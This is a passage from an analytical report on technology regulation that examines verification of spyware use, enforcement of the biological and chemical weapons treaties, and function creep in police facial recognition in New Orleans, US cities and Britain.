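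Court records are also less informative about spyware than about wiretaps. A wiretap captures communications only as they happen, so a two-week warrant yields two weeks of calls. Spyware can copy everything already on the phone. The inquiry concluded that a start date and a duration do not effectively limit such access, and Brejza's stolen messages went back ten years. A judge could order the agency to collect nothing from before a certain date, but would need an independent log to check that it had obeyed.

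Notifying people after they have been secretly watched lets them complain about surveillance they didn't know about at the time. The inquiry cited a 2015 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, *Roman Zakharov v. Russia*, as requiring notice to people under secret surveillance. Notifying targets of spyware is no harder than notifying targets of wiretaps. Poland instead gave its authorities more grounds for refusing to tell people what data they held.

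The wiretap comparison shows that a condition can still work when use is covert if someone other than the user holds a record. Spyware vendors could play part of the telephone company's role. The EDPS observed that a vendor can host the spyware on its own cloud servers and keep control over customers. Paragon told Wired that its system stops working within about 12 hours without essential updates, so a regulator could require the company to withhold them. A cutoff may not always work, though. Sandvik points to Russia's use of a phone-extraction tool from a different company, Cellebrite, after Cellebrite had cancelled the contract.

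A spyware vendor is also a less independent witness than a telephone company, because the agencies it would have to report are its customers. A telephone company gets most of its income from ordinary subscribers. Apple and WhatsApp have a stronger interest in exposing attacks because their users are the victims. They can warn a target, but they see only some attacks and have no access to the warrant.

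### When forced disclosure can help

Hidden use is a decisive reason to ban a technology when the user controls all the evidence and can keep it secret. A law can solve this problem if it can make someone else preserve the evidence or release it.

| What to check | Covertness is probably decisive | Disclosure can probably repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Records of use | Only the user has them | A company or court keeps a separate copy |
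| Physical or digital traces | They vanish before anyone can look | They last long enough for an outside examiner |
| Notice to the target | The user decides whether to send it | A court sends it by default after a fixed time |
| State secrecy | The user can withhold the file from everyone | An independent body can demand the file |

Commercial spyware now fits the middle column on most of these points, but much of that results from political choices. Vendors could log each target, and courts could send the notices. In the earlier example, telling every target would raise the chance of punishment from 2% to 10%. If logs also identified the responsible official every time, the chance would rise to 20%, so a penalty just above 500 would outweigh a gain of 100. The remaining obstacle would be a government's unwillingness to punish its own officials, which disclosure alone cannot overcome.

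Spyware purchases are easier to detect than spyware use. Poland's anti-corruption bureau used 25 million złoty (roughly €6 million) from a fund for victims of crime to buy Pegasus. State auditors found evidence of the payment in 2018, but the government at first denied the purchase and confirmed it only in January 2022. Paragon's planned stock market listing will force its parent company to publish more about its business, though probably not whose phones its customers hack. Many governments keep spyware out of their regular budgets. Poland also bought Pegasus through a Warsaw intermediary, and the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) identifies such brokers and resellers as a gap in current policy. A disclosure rule that covered only the original vendor would therefore miss part of the trade.

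## Can forbidden work be told from permitted work? Biological and chemical weapons

An inspector with full access to a biological laboratory may still be unsure whether its work is permitted, because researchers who want a vaccine study the same germs, with much the same equipment, as researchers who want a weapon. Overseeing a spy agency poses a different problem, since the agency can hide what it does. Where nobody can verify compliance, cheats have little reason to fear being caught and honest parties cannot prove that they comply.

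### How much an inspector can safely see

In Coe and Vaynman's arms-control model, a rival needs enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that it would rather exploit the other state's weaknesses than keep the agreement. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

How much access is enough depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, the inspected state has no reason to cheat in secret if

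[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects a round that has not succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than after being caught, and *k* is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward a cheat should expect to lose, either because the rival detects the work or because the finished weapon reveals it.

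Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 2. If a round of secret work succeeds 10% of the time, the rival must detect at least a third of the unsuccessful rounds. If it succeeds 20% of the time, the rival must detect 87.5% of them. If inspections that detect more than half of the unsuccessful rounds would expose too many military secrets, the two states can agree to limit the slower weapon (10%) but not the faster one (20%).

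The choice of what to forbid also affects how intrusive inspections must be. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors could check the production ban at a few large plants. Assembly is quick, takes little space and could happen at many military bases, so checking for it would reveal far more about a country's forces.

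In the model, the two sides can always reach an agreement if inspections reveal only whether a state is arming, however tempting it is to cheat. This result assumes that enough access makes detection certain. That is reasonable for battleships, but less so for a laboratory, where the difference between permitted and forbidden work may lie in what the researchers intend to do next.

### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

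Coe and Vaynman tested the model on three periods. After the Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. US intelligence could not provide it, since Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces and to the office that concealed the weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to overthrow him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

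Captured recordings of Saddam's meetings support this account of his motives. It is harder to support the further claim that Iraq would have accepted full inspection without the trade-off and that this would have prevented the 2003 war. A government that wanted to remove Saddam might have invaded even with proof that he had disarmed.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. But factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. France insisted that any limits on these forces include inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord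 of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Inspectors had wide access to defeated Germany, and Coe and Vaynman report that both Britain and France thought the supervision worked. But Vaynman and Volpe write that many of the country's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods, and that one firm produced artillery under cover of railway work. A country that cannot refuse inspection can still deceive inspectors when its machines serve both purposes.

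The Cold War test includes the best example of a way round the trade-off. Negotiations on intermediate-range missiles stalled in the early 1980s over an American demand for inspections "anytime, anywhere", which the Americans later decided they could not accept themselves. In the second round, they proposed entering only one missile factory and placing a sensor at its exit. The sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile concluded that its generals were protecting their own incompetence more than the country's military strength. The resulting 1987 treaty eliminated the whole class of land-based intermediate-range missiles.

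The arms races in these three periods account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe identified two features of a technology that affect how severe the trade-off is. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell forbidden activity from permitted activity. Integration is how widely people use the technology, and so how much else an inspector would learn. They judged distinguishability by the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert civilian versions. They judged integration by the technology's range of uses and marginal cost.

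They then rated 24 military technologies as high or low on both measures. Some changed over time, which gave 29 cases.

| Can an observer tell forbidden from permitted use? | How widely do people use it? | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | Narrowly | 2 | The superpowers limited long-range missiles and kept nuclear weapons out of orbit |
| With difficulty | Narrowly | 6 | States agreed to inspections for nuclear and chemical technology, but reached no agreement on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
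| Easily | Widely | 16 | States agreed many limits and checked them through intelligence or tightly restricted inspections |
| With difficulty | Widely | 5 | Attempts to limit cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and later space weapons failed; biological weapons got a treaty without inspectors |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the bottom row a "dead zone", and they expect military AI to fall into it. Anti-satellite weapons show why agreement is so hard in such cases. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it. In talks that began in 1978, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Close inspection might have provided that proof, but by then satellites also supported ordinary military operations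 and commercial shipping, so inspectors would have learned about much more than weapons.

Peaceful and military nuclear work are also hard to tell apart, since the same plants can produce fuel for power stations and material for bombs. But few secrets unrelated to nuclear work are kept near a reactor. In 1967 West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it also saw that inspections would show the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb. This helps explain why nuclear inspection worked better than the American consultants of 1946 had expected.

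The 29 cases can't show how much of the pattern is due to technology. Vaynman and Volpe estimate technology's effect with all else equal, which was rarely true in practice. They treat several cases as neutral because other causes, such as the power of victors over a defeated country, may explain the result. Their two-way ratings also hide differences of degree. They were right to leave out components such as semiconductors. States had little reason to limit these in the first place, so including them would have filled the dead zone with cases that seemed to confirm the theory.

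Even a well-documented success can have two explanations. A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers agreed to limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say the missiles had become easier to identify, because armies kept them in underground silos while civilian space rockets grew larger and flew from well-known sites. Both changes happened over the same few years, so we can't separate their effects in this case.

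### What finding the equipment proves

When forbidden work is hard to tell from permitted work, even a correct observation can be nearly useless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sites are cheating, so an inspector who knows nothing else gives each site a 1% chance of cheating. All 10 cheating sites own a certain piece of equipment, and the inspector finds it at one site. How much this raises the chance that the site is cheating depends on how many honest sites also own the equipment.

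| Share of honest sites with the equipment | Honest owners | Cheating owners | Chance that an owner is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 891 | 10 | 10 ÷ 901, about 1.1% |
| 1% | About 10 | 10 | 10 ÷ 19.9, about 50% |

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much finding the equipment should raise suspicion. If nearly every site owns it, finding it raises the probability that a site is cheating from 1% to 1.1%, and inspectors would have to investigate about 90 owners for every cheat among them. If a rule allows only 1% of honest sites to own it, finding it raises that probability to about 50%. This is the main argument that bans on possession are easier to verify than rules about purpose, since a ban removes the innocent owners among whom a cheat could hide.

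The calculation depends on inspectors being able to find the cheats' equipment, which a ban gives cheats more reason to hide. Suppose inspectors find it at only 2 of the 10 cheating sites, while the 10 or so honest owners with permission display theirs. The chance that a known owner is cheating drops to about 17%, and inspectors miss the other eight cheats. A ban on possession therefore works best for objects that are large, or that inspectors can detect from the power they use or the supplies they need.

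Licensing makes unregistered equipment a violation in itself, so it can provide much of the same benefit, but only if the register stays short. With 891 honest owners on the register, an unlicensed cheat would still be exposed, but a licensed one could easily hide among them.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons forbid states to make or keep germs or toxic chemicals for use as weapons, but allow them for peaceful work in types and quantities that fit its purpose. Each treaty therefore bans the weapons categorically but sets conditions on the materials. An inspector who finds a dangerous germ in a laboratory cannot tell from that alone whether the work is forbidden, much as an inspector cannot tell from finding equipment that 90% of honest sites own.

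The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe report that its drafters left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections on its territory. The United States had already decided to end its own biological weapons programme, which it thought had little military use, and assumed the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat.

That assumption was wrong. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but then built a large secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian research. Other states found the violation hard to detect. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but they looked much like those of a legitimate medical institute. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such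 weak compliance.

CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports on the current talks, gives a more favorable view of the treaty, crediting it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, as many experts had feared they would. Both judgments could be right, because a treaty can discourage states that have only a weak interest in a weapon while failing to stop a determined cheat. But many governments also doubted that the weapons were useful, so their restraint does not prove that the treaty worked.

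Governments tried to add a binding verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Negotiators had argued that equipment suitable for making biological weapons was so widespread that only intrusive inspections could verify the treaty. Biotechnology companies campaigned against inspections because they feared exposing their trade secrets.

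Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the treaty's members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group decides by consensus, so one country can block a text. Most delegations support the general direction, but Iran and Russia have objected in recent sessions, and in August 2026 the United States questioned references to legally binding measures. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another serious dispute, over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. Some governments want easier access for peaceful work, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports.

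According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of the August session. This is less progress towards an inspection system than it sounds, because the agreed text on verification mostly lists subjects for further discussion. CBW Events describes plans for another working group to hold that discussion. The present group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026. An Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference warned that the whole process "risks imploding" if the group fails.

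### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, faced a similar problem. Many commercial plants can make a wide range of products, and it may be impossible to tell from the outside which one a plant is making. Cities disinfect water with chlorine, which armies have also used as a weapon. Yet this treaty has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

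The treaty sorts the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules. In Vaynman and Volpe's summary, Schedule 1 covers warfare agents and their closest precursors, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with legitimate commercial uses in small quantities, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Controls are strictest for Schedule 1 chemicals, which states may keep only in small amounts for purposes such as research and protection. The treaty thus applies the Bayes calculation by restricting possession most where honest owners are rare and relying on declarations and inspections where they are common.

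States must declare their weapons and production plants, and destroy the weapons under OPCW supervision. Inspectors also visit commercial plants that handle listed chemicals. They can in principle demand access to any site, but the host may "manage" that access by locking data in a safe or covering sensitive equipment. This lets a state protect unrelated secrets without turning inspectors away. The OPCW also resembles the third party that Coe and Vaynman propose as a remedy, which would report only whether a state is complying. They caution that such a third party works only if both sides trust it.

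The system has worked better for weapons that governments declared than for weapons they hid. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile. Syria declared a stockpile when it joined the treaty in 2013, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons after that. In 2021 the treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights.

While Bashar al-Assad was in power, inspectors could establish that Syria had broken the treaty but could not force him to hand over what he had hidden. The fall of his government in December 2024 gave them much better access. In July 2026 the OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus, Eyon (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs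 that Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

### How much technology explains

Vaynman and Volpe rate modern biological and chemical technology the same. In both fields, forbidden work is hard to tell from permitted work, the weapons have a narrow military role, and civilian industry uses the technology widely. But they place the two treaties in different rows of the table. In the chemical talks, military officials saw benefits in inspection and companies eventually accepted it, while in the biological talks commercial worries prevailed. The historical record supports this explanation, but nobody could have predicted from the ratings alone which treaty would get inspectors.

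Some of the difference between chemical and biological weapons is technical, and a rating of high or low hides it. An army needs chemical weapons in bulk, so inspectors can look for large stocks and compare a plant's declared output with its supplies. Inspectors learn much less from measuring quantities of germs, because a laboratory can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a tiny sample. The chemical industry was also mature by the 1990s, with fewer valuable secrets to lose, and many governments already inspected it for safety and pollution.

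Politics explains more of what happened in 1972 than technology does. Commercial genetic engineering began only after scientists developed a key technique in 1973, so the treaty's drafters had hardly any modern biotechnology industry to protect. The main obstacle was the Soviet government's refusal to accept intrusive inspections, which it also refused for chemical weapons. It changed its position on chemical weapons in 1987, although the chemistry had not changed comparably. By 2001 the biotechnology industry was large and secretive, so technology had become a much bigger part of the problem.

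This history also shows that unverifiable compliance is a limited argument for a ban. Banning biological weapons outright did not make them easier to detect, because the materials stayed in legitimate laboratories. Banning the materials would make cheats easier to spot, but would also end much of the research that protects people from disease. A ban improves verification only when it leaves few honest owners and society can manage without their work. Where the loss would be too great, a regulator can still apply the same idea to a short list of items that few honest laboratories need.

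Another option is to forbid only the use of these weapons. Individual delegates in Geneva have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better than the current talks. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological and chemical weapons but not their possession, because it would cover investigations of alleged use. An attack leaves victims and physical traces, so investigators would not have to infer a laboratory's purpose from its equipment. They would still have to tell a deliberate outbreak from a natural one, and they could begin only after people had fallen ill.

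## Will permitted uses spread? Police facial recognition

A conditional rule can protect people less over time because the list of permitted uses can grow, even when an inspector can see every use of a technology and tell permitted uses from forbidden ones. For example, a city might let its police use facial recognition to find kidnapped children. After a dozen small changes over ten years, officers might be allowed to use the same cameras to look for people with unpaid fines. Anyone deciding whether to accept the original rule needs to know how likely it is to be expanded in this way.

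### What counts as function creep

The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that writers on surveillance readily use the term "function creep" but seldom define it. His definition, quoted by the research digest The Living Library, is "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". The proper activity is the job people accepted the system to do. The change is transformative because it makes the system a different kind of thing, and imperceptible because it happens in steps too small to start a debate.

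Innovation also changes systems, but Koops reserves "function creep" for a change in kind that people have not recognised as one, and so have not discussed. For a police force, buying sharper cameras is innovation, but using a system meant for finding murder suspects to look for people who have overstayed a visa changes what the system is for. If legislators debate the new use and vote for it, the change is not function creep, even if it is a mistake, because people had a chance to reject it.

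### How uses spread

New uses are easy to add once the equipment is in place. New Orleans began putting up police cameras across the city in late 2017 under a $40 million safety plan, according to The Lens' *Neighborhoods Watched*. A private network in the same city grew from around 1,500 cameras in 2015 to more than 5,000 a decade later and added facial recognition during that time, according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. Agencies can reuse data as easily as cameras. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that British proposals include possible police access to passport and driving-licence databases, although people provided the photographs in them to travel and drive.

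Small extensions are hard to oppose one at a time. If police may use facial recognition to search for a murderer, using it to search for a robber doesn't seem very different. Once they may search for robbers, officials compare the next request with robbery instead of murder, so nobody has to defend the full list of permitted uses.

Serious crimes create pressure to loosen safeguards that slow the police down, and those safeguards may be hard to restore. Suppose a council with strict rules has a 20% chance of loosening them each year, and a council with loose rules has a 20% chance of tightening them. Over the long run, the rules will be loose half the time. If the chance of tightening is only 5%, because officers have come to rely on the technology, the rules will be loose 80% of the time (20 ÷ (20 + 5)).

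People also get used to surveillance. In Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025), a New Orleans bar owner who hosts a facial recognition camera said he supports such systems more than he did ten years ago. One bar owner is weak evidence about the public, and he had a reason beyond habit to change his mind, since he said that he and his staff feel safer.

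This spread is not inevitable. Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, criticised the idea that surveillance technologies spread by a logic of their own, and pointed to research that explains creep by what people do, such as users who think up new purposes. Some American cities are counterexamples. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, recalls that police in Tampa, Florida, tried live facial recognition in 2001 and stopped using it after it failed to identify anyone in their database. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar technology but never switched it on, because they realised how many people opposed it. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which wants the New Orleans system shut down, so these examples count against the simplest version of his own side's argument.

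### Hartzog and Selinger's argument

Hartzog and Selinger began their 2018 case for a total ban on facial recognition with its attractions, such as finding missing people, making schools safer and replacing passwords. They compared these benefits to the Trojan horse, a welcome gift with danger inside. In a longer version, *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020), they argued that nothing in American experience came close to facial recognition for tracking citizens.

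Their argument has several steps, and most of them are claims that evidence could support or refute.

| Step | Kind of claim | How well it stands up |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot easily hide their faces, and cameras can read them from far away | Empirical | Largely true, and a real difference from fingerprints |
| Databases linking names to faces already exist | Empirical | True; driver's licence records are one example |
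| One more scan costs very little | Empirical | True of the software, though a legal procedure can make each search slow |
| Everyday use leads people to accept wider use | Empirical prediction | Plausible, but some cities have drawn back |
| Rules will fail to stop the spread | Empirical prediction | The main point in dispute |
| Losing anonymity in public is worse than losing the benefits | Moral judgment | Evidence about harms and benefits can inform it but not settle it |

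Hartzog made the points about faces and databases in Stanford CIS's *We Built an 'Unbelievable' (but Legal) Facial Recognition Machine*. Together with low cost, they show that mass surveillance is feasible but not that it will happen, since they were equally true in the cities that left their systems switched off.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the prediction about rules. Hartzog argued in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even seemingly benign uses help to make the technology normal, and that current US laws speed up a slide that makes mass surveillance "nearly inevitable". The likelihood of that slide depends on the likelihood of each step. Suppose that five extensions separate a narrow rule from mass surveillance, and that each has an 80% chance of passing once the one before it has passed. The chance that all five pass is about 33% (0.8⁵).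 If each has a 95% chance, the figure is about 77%. Mass surveillance is "nearly inevitable" only if each extension is almost certain to pass, or if the legislature can vote again on every extension it rejects.

A predicted probability of 33% could still justify a ban if the end state were bad enough. But the same votes could also overturn a ban, so comparing a ban with conditional rules also requires an estimate of how long the ban would last.

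### New Orleans, 2020 to 2026

The New Orleans police denied for years that they used facial recognition. In 2020 the local news site The Lens revealed that detectives had been asking the state police and the FBI to run searches for them. The police superintendent at the time said he hadn't known his department had access. A month after the story, the city council voted 6–1 for a ban, as The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* reports. The ban forbade officials to use the technology or any information derived from it, but allowed evidence that someone else had produced without the city's request or knowledge.

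The requests that The Lens described date from before the city banned facial recognition. They prove that the police had concealed their use of it, but not that the police broke the ban. Later accounts, however, often state that the police used it for years while the city prohibited it.

The ban lasted less than two years. Homicides rose, the mayor and police leaders pressed for access, and in July 2022 the council voted four to two to replace the ban with a conditional rule. ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* lists the conditions. Police could request a search only in a violent crime or missing person case, after exhausting other methods and with a supervisor's permission. A state centre would run the photograph, and several of its staff had to agree on a match. Nobody could use the technology for general tracking of people in public.

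The draft safeguards had also required a judge's approval for each request, which was the strongest safeguard. The judges objected that nobody had explained to them how the technology worked, so the council removed the requirement before the first search and invited the court to join a working group, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). The council did keep a duty to report requests every quarter and barred searches in investigations of abortion or consensual sex between adults.

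A federal audit found that officers made only 19 requests in 2023, one of which produced a useful match. Several investigators said the delay and poor results made them reluctant to ask again. This evidence made the rule look strict, perhaps too strict.

Officers had a faster alternative in Project NOLA, a nonprofit that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009. It runs more than 5,000 cameras on private property, about 200 of which can recognise faces. Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025) summarises the Washington Post investigation that exposed the officers' use of the network. Individual officers signed up through an app, which alerted their phones when a camera detected someone on Project NOLA's watchlist. The city had no contract with the group. The alerts had gone on for at least two years and, according to Stanley, played a role in dozens of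 arrests. The police did not tell the people they arrested about the alerts.

Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Michigan Public, called the arrangement a "shell game" because surveillance by private citizens can get around the legal limits on police. Lagarde disagrees. He says he asks police for a case number with every facial recognition request, and that anyone hosting a camera can unplug it. But the hosts can't see who is on the watchlist, which in late 2025 held about 250 people, some of whom Lagarde had picked himself.

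Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick stopped the live alerts in April 2025, after a police captain raised doubts and while the Post was requesting records. She also asked the council to loosen the rules. The council considered an ordinance that would allow live recognition by the police or a contractor but ban using the data for immigration enforcement (Biometric Update, *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*). Its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025 for further study, citing a new state law on immigration enforcement among other reasons (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). The ACLU of Louisiana doubted that a city ordinance could protect anyone if the state or federal government demanded access to a system the city had built.

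The pause was only partial, because Project NOLA kept sending matches to the state police and federal agencies, and "unsolicited" tips to the city's own officers. Emails that Stanley describes show officers still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 so that he could locate suspects. The department dismissed a complaint about this, saying that asking someone else for a search is not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley infers that the practice was still going on in April 2026, but the emails stop in November 2025.

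Other evidence suggests that the rules had some effect. According to Biometric Update, Project NOLA said that police requests for its footage fell by nearly 80% after supervisors reportedly warned officers that they could be disciplined. Project NOLA has an interest in showing that restrictions hurt policing, but a fall of anything like that size would mean that officers respond to a credible threat of discipline. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that when Project NOLA restored the department's access to live video in November 2025, it left the facial recognition alerts off.

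The council has since tightened its control over police technology. In August 2026 it unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). On 31 August the city announced that it would not apply to a $300 million federal programme that pays for policing technology in cities that help with deportations. Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police*, notes that New Orleans was short of money and that local activists had campaigned against applying.

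New Orleans is good evidence for Hartzog and Selinger's claim that police will bypass a slow legal procedure when a free and instant alternative exists. It is weaker evidence for their claim that use makes the public accept more use, because the council declined to legalise the live alerts once they became known. Much of what happened is also not function creep in Koops's sense. The council reversed the ban in an open vote, and the live alerts appear to have broken a condition already in force, which makes them covert use.

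### San Francisco and Austin

San Francisco banned police use of facial recognition in 2019 and Austin, Texas, in 2020. In a Washington Post investigation, MacMillan (2024) found that officers in both cities had asked other agencies to run searches for them. An officer in Leander, about 30 miles north of Austin, ran most of the Austin searches, and Austin detectives shared his name as someone who could help. Austin's council had tried to prevent this by also forbidding the use of information obtained from the technology.

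| City | Rule in force | What police received | How it became known | Known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | Conditional rule from 2022 | Live alerts from a private network of about 200 cameras | Press investigation | Dozens of arrests |
| San Francisco | Ban from 2019 | Searches of single photographs by outside agencies | The police department's report to the city | At least 5 searches, with no matches |
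| Austin | Ban from 2020 | Searches of single photographs by a neighbouring force | Public records and confidential sources | At least 13 searches, some with matches |

The counts can't show that bans are broken rarely and conditional rules often, because arrests and searches are different units. An arrest may follow thousands of scans, while a search is a single query that may not lead to an arrest. Live recognition also checks everyone who walks past a camera, whereas a photograph search checks one suspect.

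The violations also came to light differently in each city. San Francisco's police admitted their five cases in the report they must make each year on their use of surveillance technology, while reporters found Austin's 13. If San Francisco's police disclosed every violation and reporters found one in ten of Austin's, the true totals would be 5 in San Francisco and 130 in Austin. If the police disclosed one in fifty and reporters found all of Austin's, the totals would be 250 and 13. A former San Francisco district attorney told MacMillan that police there commonly sent out flyers of suspects and waited for other forces to run the faces through facial recognition without being asked. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory".

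It is safer to conclude only that a local rule, whether a ban or a conditional rule, is weak when the next town, the state or a private group can legally do what it forbids. In each of the three cities, officers got their results from someone outside the department whom the city's rule did not cover. A Pittsburgh councilman predicted this in 2020, when he called his city's ban "window dressing" because the state would still run searches. San Francisco also imposed no consequences on its police for searches that their own spokesman said had violated the ordinance. Raising the penalty would be a natural next step under either kind of rule.

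### The case for conditions

Britain is trying to govern facial recognition nationally, so that the rules would no longer differ from town to town. Under the law the Home Office announced on 4 November 2026, police could use the technology only where they believe wanted people may be present. Independent testers would have to check it for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would oversee all forces and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using it. Shops and other businesses, the kind of private operator that New Orleans left out, would get their own legal code.

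The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, recorded 962 arrests from facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the government's consultation paper, Home Office (2025). Fixed cameras in the London district of Croydon led to 173 arrests in about six months, including those of suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime there fell by 10.5% from the year before. The arrests are a benefit that a ban would give up. The fall in crime is harder to attribute to the cameras without a comparison with similar districts, where crime may also have fallen.

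Facial recognition is becoming more accurate, but police can still stop more innocent people if they expand their watchlists. Live facial recognition software compares each passing face with every face on the watchlist. Suppose it wrongly matches one pair of faces in ten million. If 100,000 people pass a camera and the watchlist has 1,000 faces, the software makes 100 million comparisons and produces about 10 false alerts. With 10,000 faces on the list, it produces about 100. A tenfold increase in the watchlist can therefore cancel out a tenfold reduction in the error rate.

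Errors have not affected everyone equally. MacMillan counted at least seven innocent Americans who had sued over wrongful arrests involving the technology, six of them Black. The Home Office says independent testers have checked the live system, and that a new algorithm for searching recorded images, which forces can adopt from 2027, is highly accurate and without bias. If that proves true in use, the objection that errors are biased becomes much weaker, but better software does not stop the technology's uses from spreading.

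Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, argued for proportionate rules based on evidence and context. He proposed that an act of Parliament set the general rules, key safeguards and oversight, while secondary legislation, which ministers can change more quickly, sets the details for specific technologies. This would help the rules keep up with technology that changes every year, but it also creates a risk that permitted uses will spread, because ministers could add purposes with less debate. Keeping the purposes in the act and only the technical standards in secondary legislation would preserve most of the flexibility and require an open vote on each new use.

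Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, also supports police use if it is lawful, proportionate, transparent and subject to effective safeguards (*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, 2026). William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police biometrics and public cameras. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (17 November 2026), he welcomed the November plan but listed questions it leaves open: which safeguards would be in the act itself, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. How well the framework prevents permitted uses from spreading will depend on the answers, and the bill has yet to reach Parliament.

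Supporters of conditions can also cite the repeal in New Orleans to argue that a ban offers little lasting protection if a council drops it when crime rises. They can add that police have less reason to look for a way round the law if they can use the technology legally in serious cases. That depends on the legal route being quick enough. New Orleans had conditions too, and its officers chose the unofficial alerts over a procedure that had helped them once in 19 attempts.

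### Signs that uses are spreading

An overseer can detect whether a system's uses have spread by writing down what the system is for on the day it starts and comparing each year's use with that description.

| What to compare | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Purposes and offences | British live recognition has moved beyond crime to administrative immigration enforcement |
| People on the watchlist | Project NOLA's staff reportedly added associates of suspected gang members after finding them on social media |
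| Tasks | New Orleans officers asked for the earlier movements of suspects who were already in custody |
| Recipients | Someone in city government gave Project NOLA's footage of a crime scene to a reality television show |
| Devices | Webster expects facial recognition to spread to body-worn cameras and drones |
| Storage | Project NOLA's website gave about 10 days for video in 2025, and Stanley reported 30 days in 2026 |

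Some of these changes are more worrying than others. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) reports that the Home Office published its immigration policy and safeguards, so opponents could see the change and criticise it. One group, the3million, warned that mistakes in immigration records could get people wrongly flagged. But Parliament had not yet passed a specific law on the technology, so no legislature had voted on the extension. The two storage periods may describe different kinds of recording, so an auditor would need to check before calling the difference an extension.

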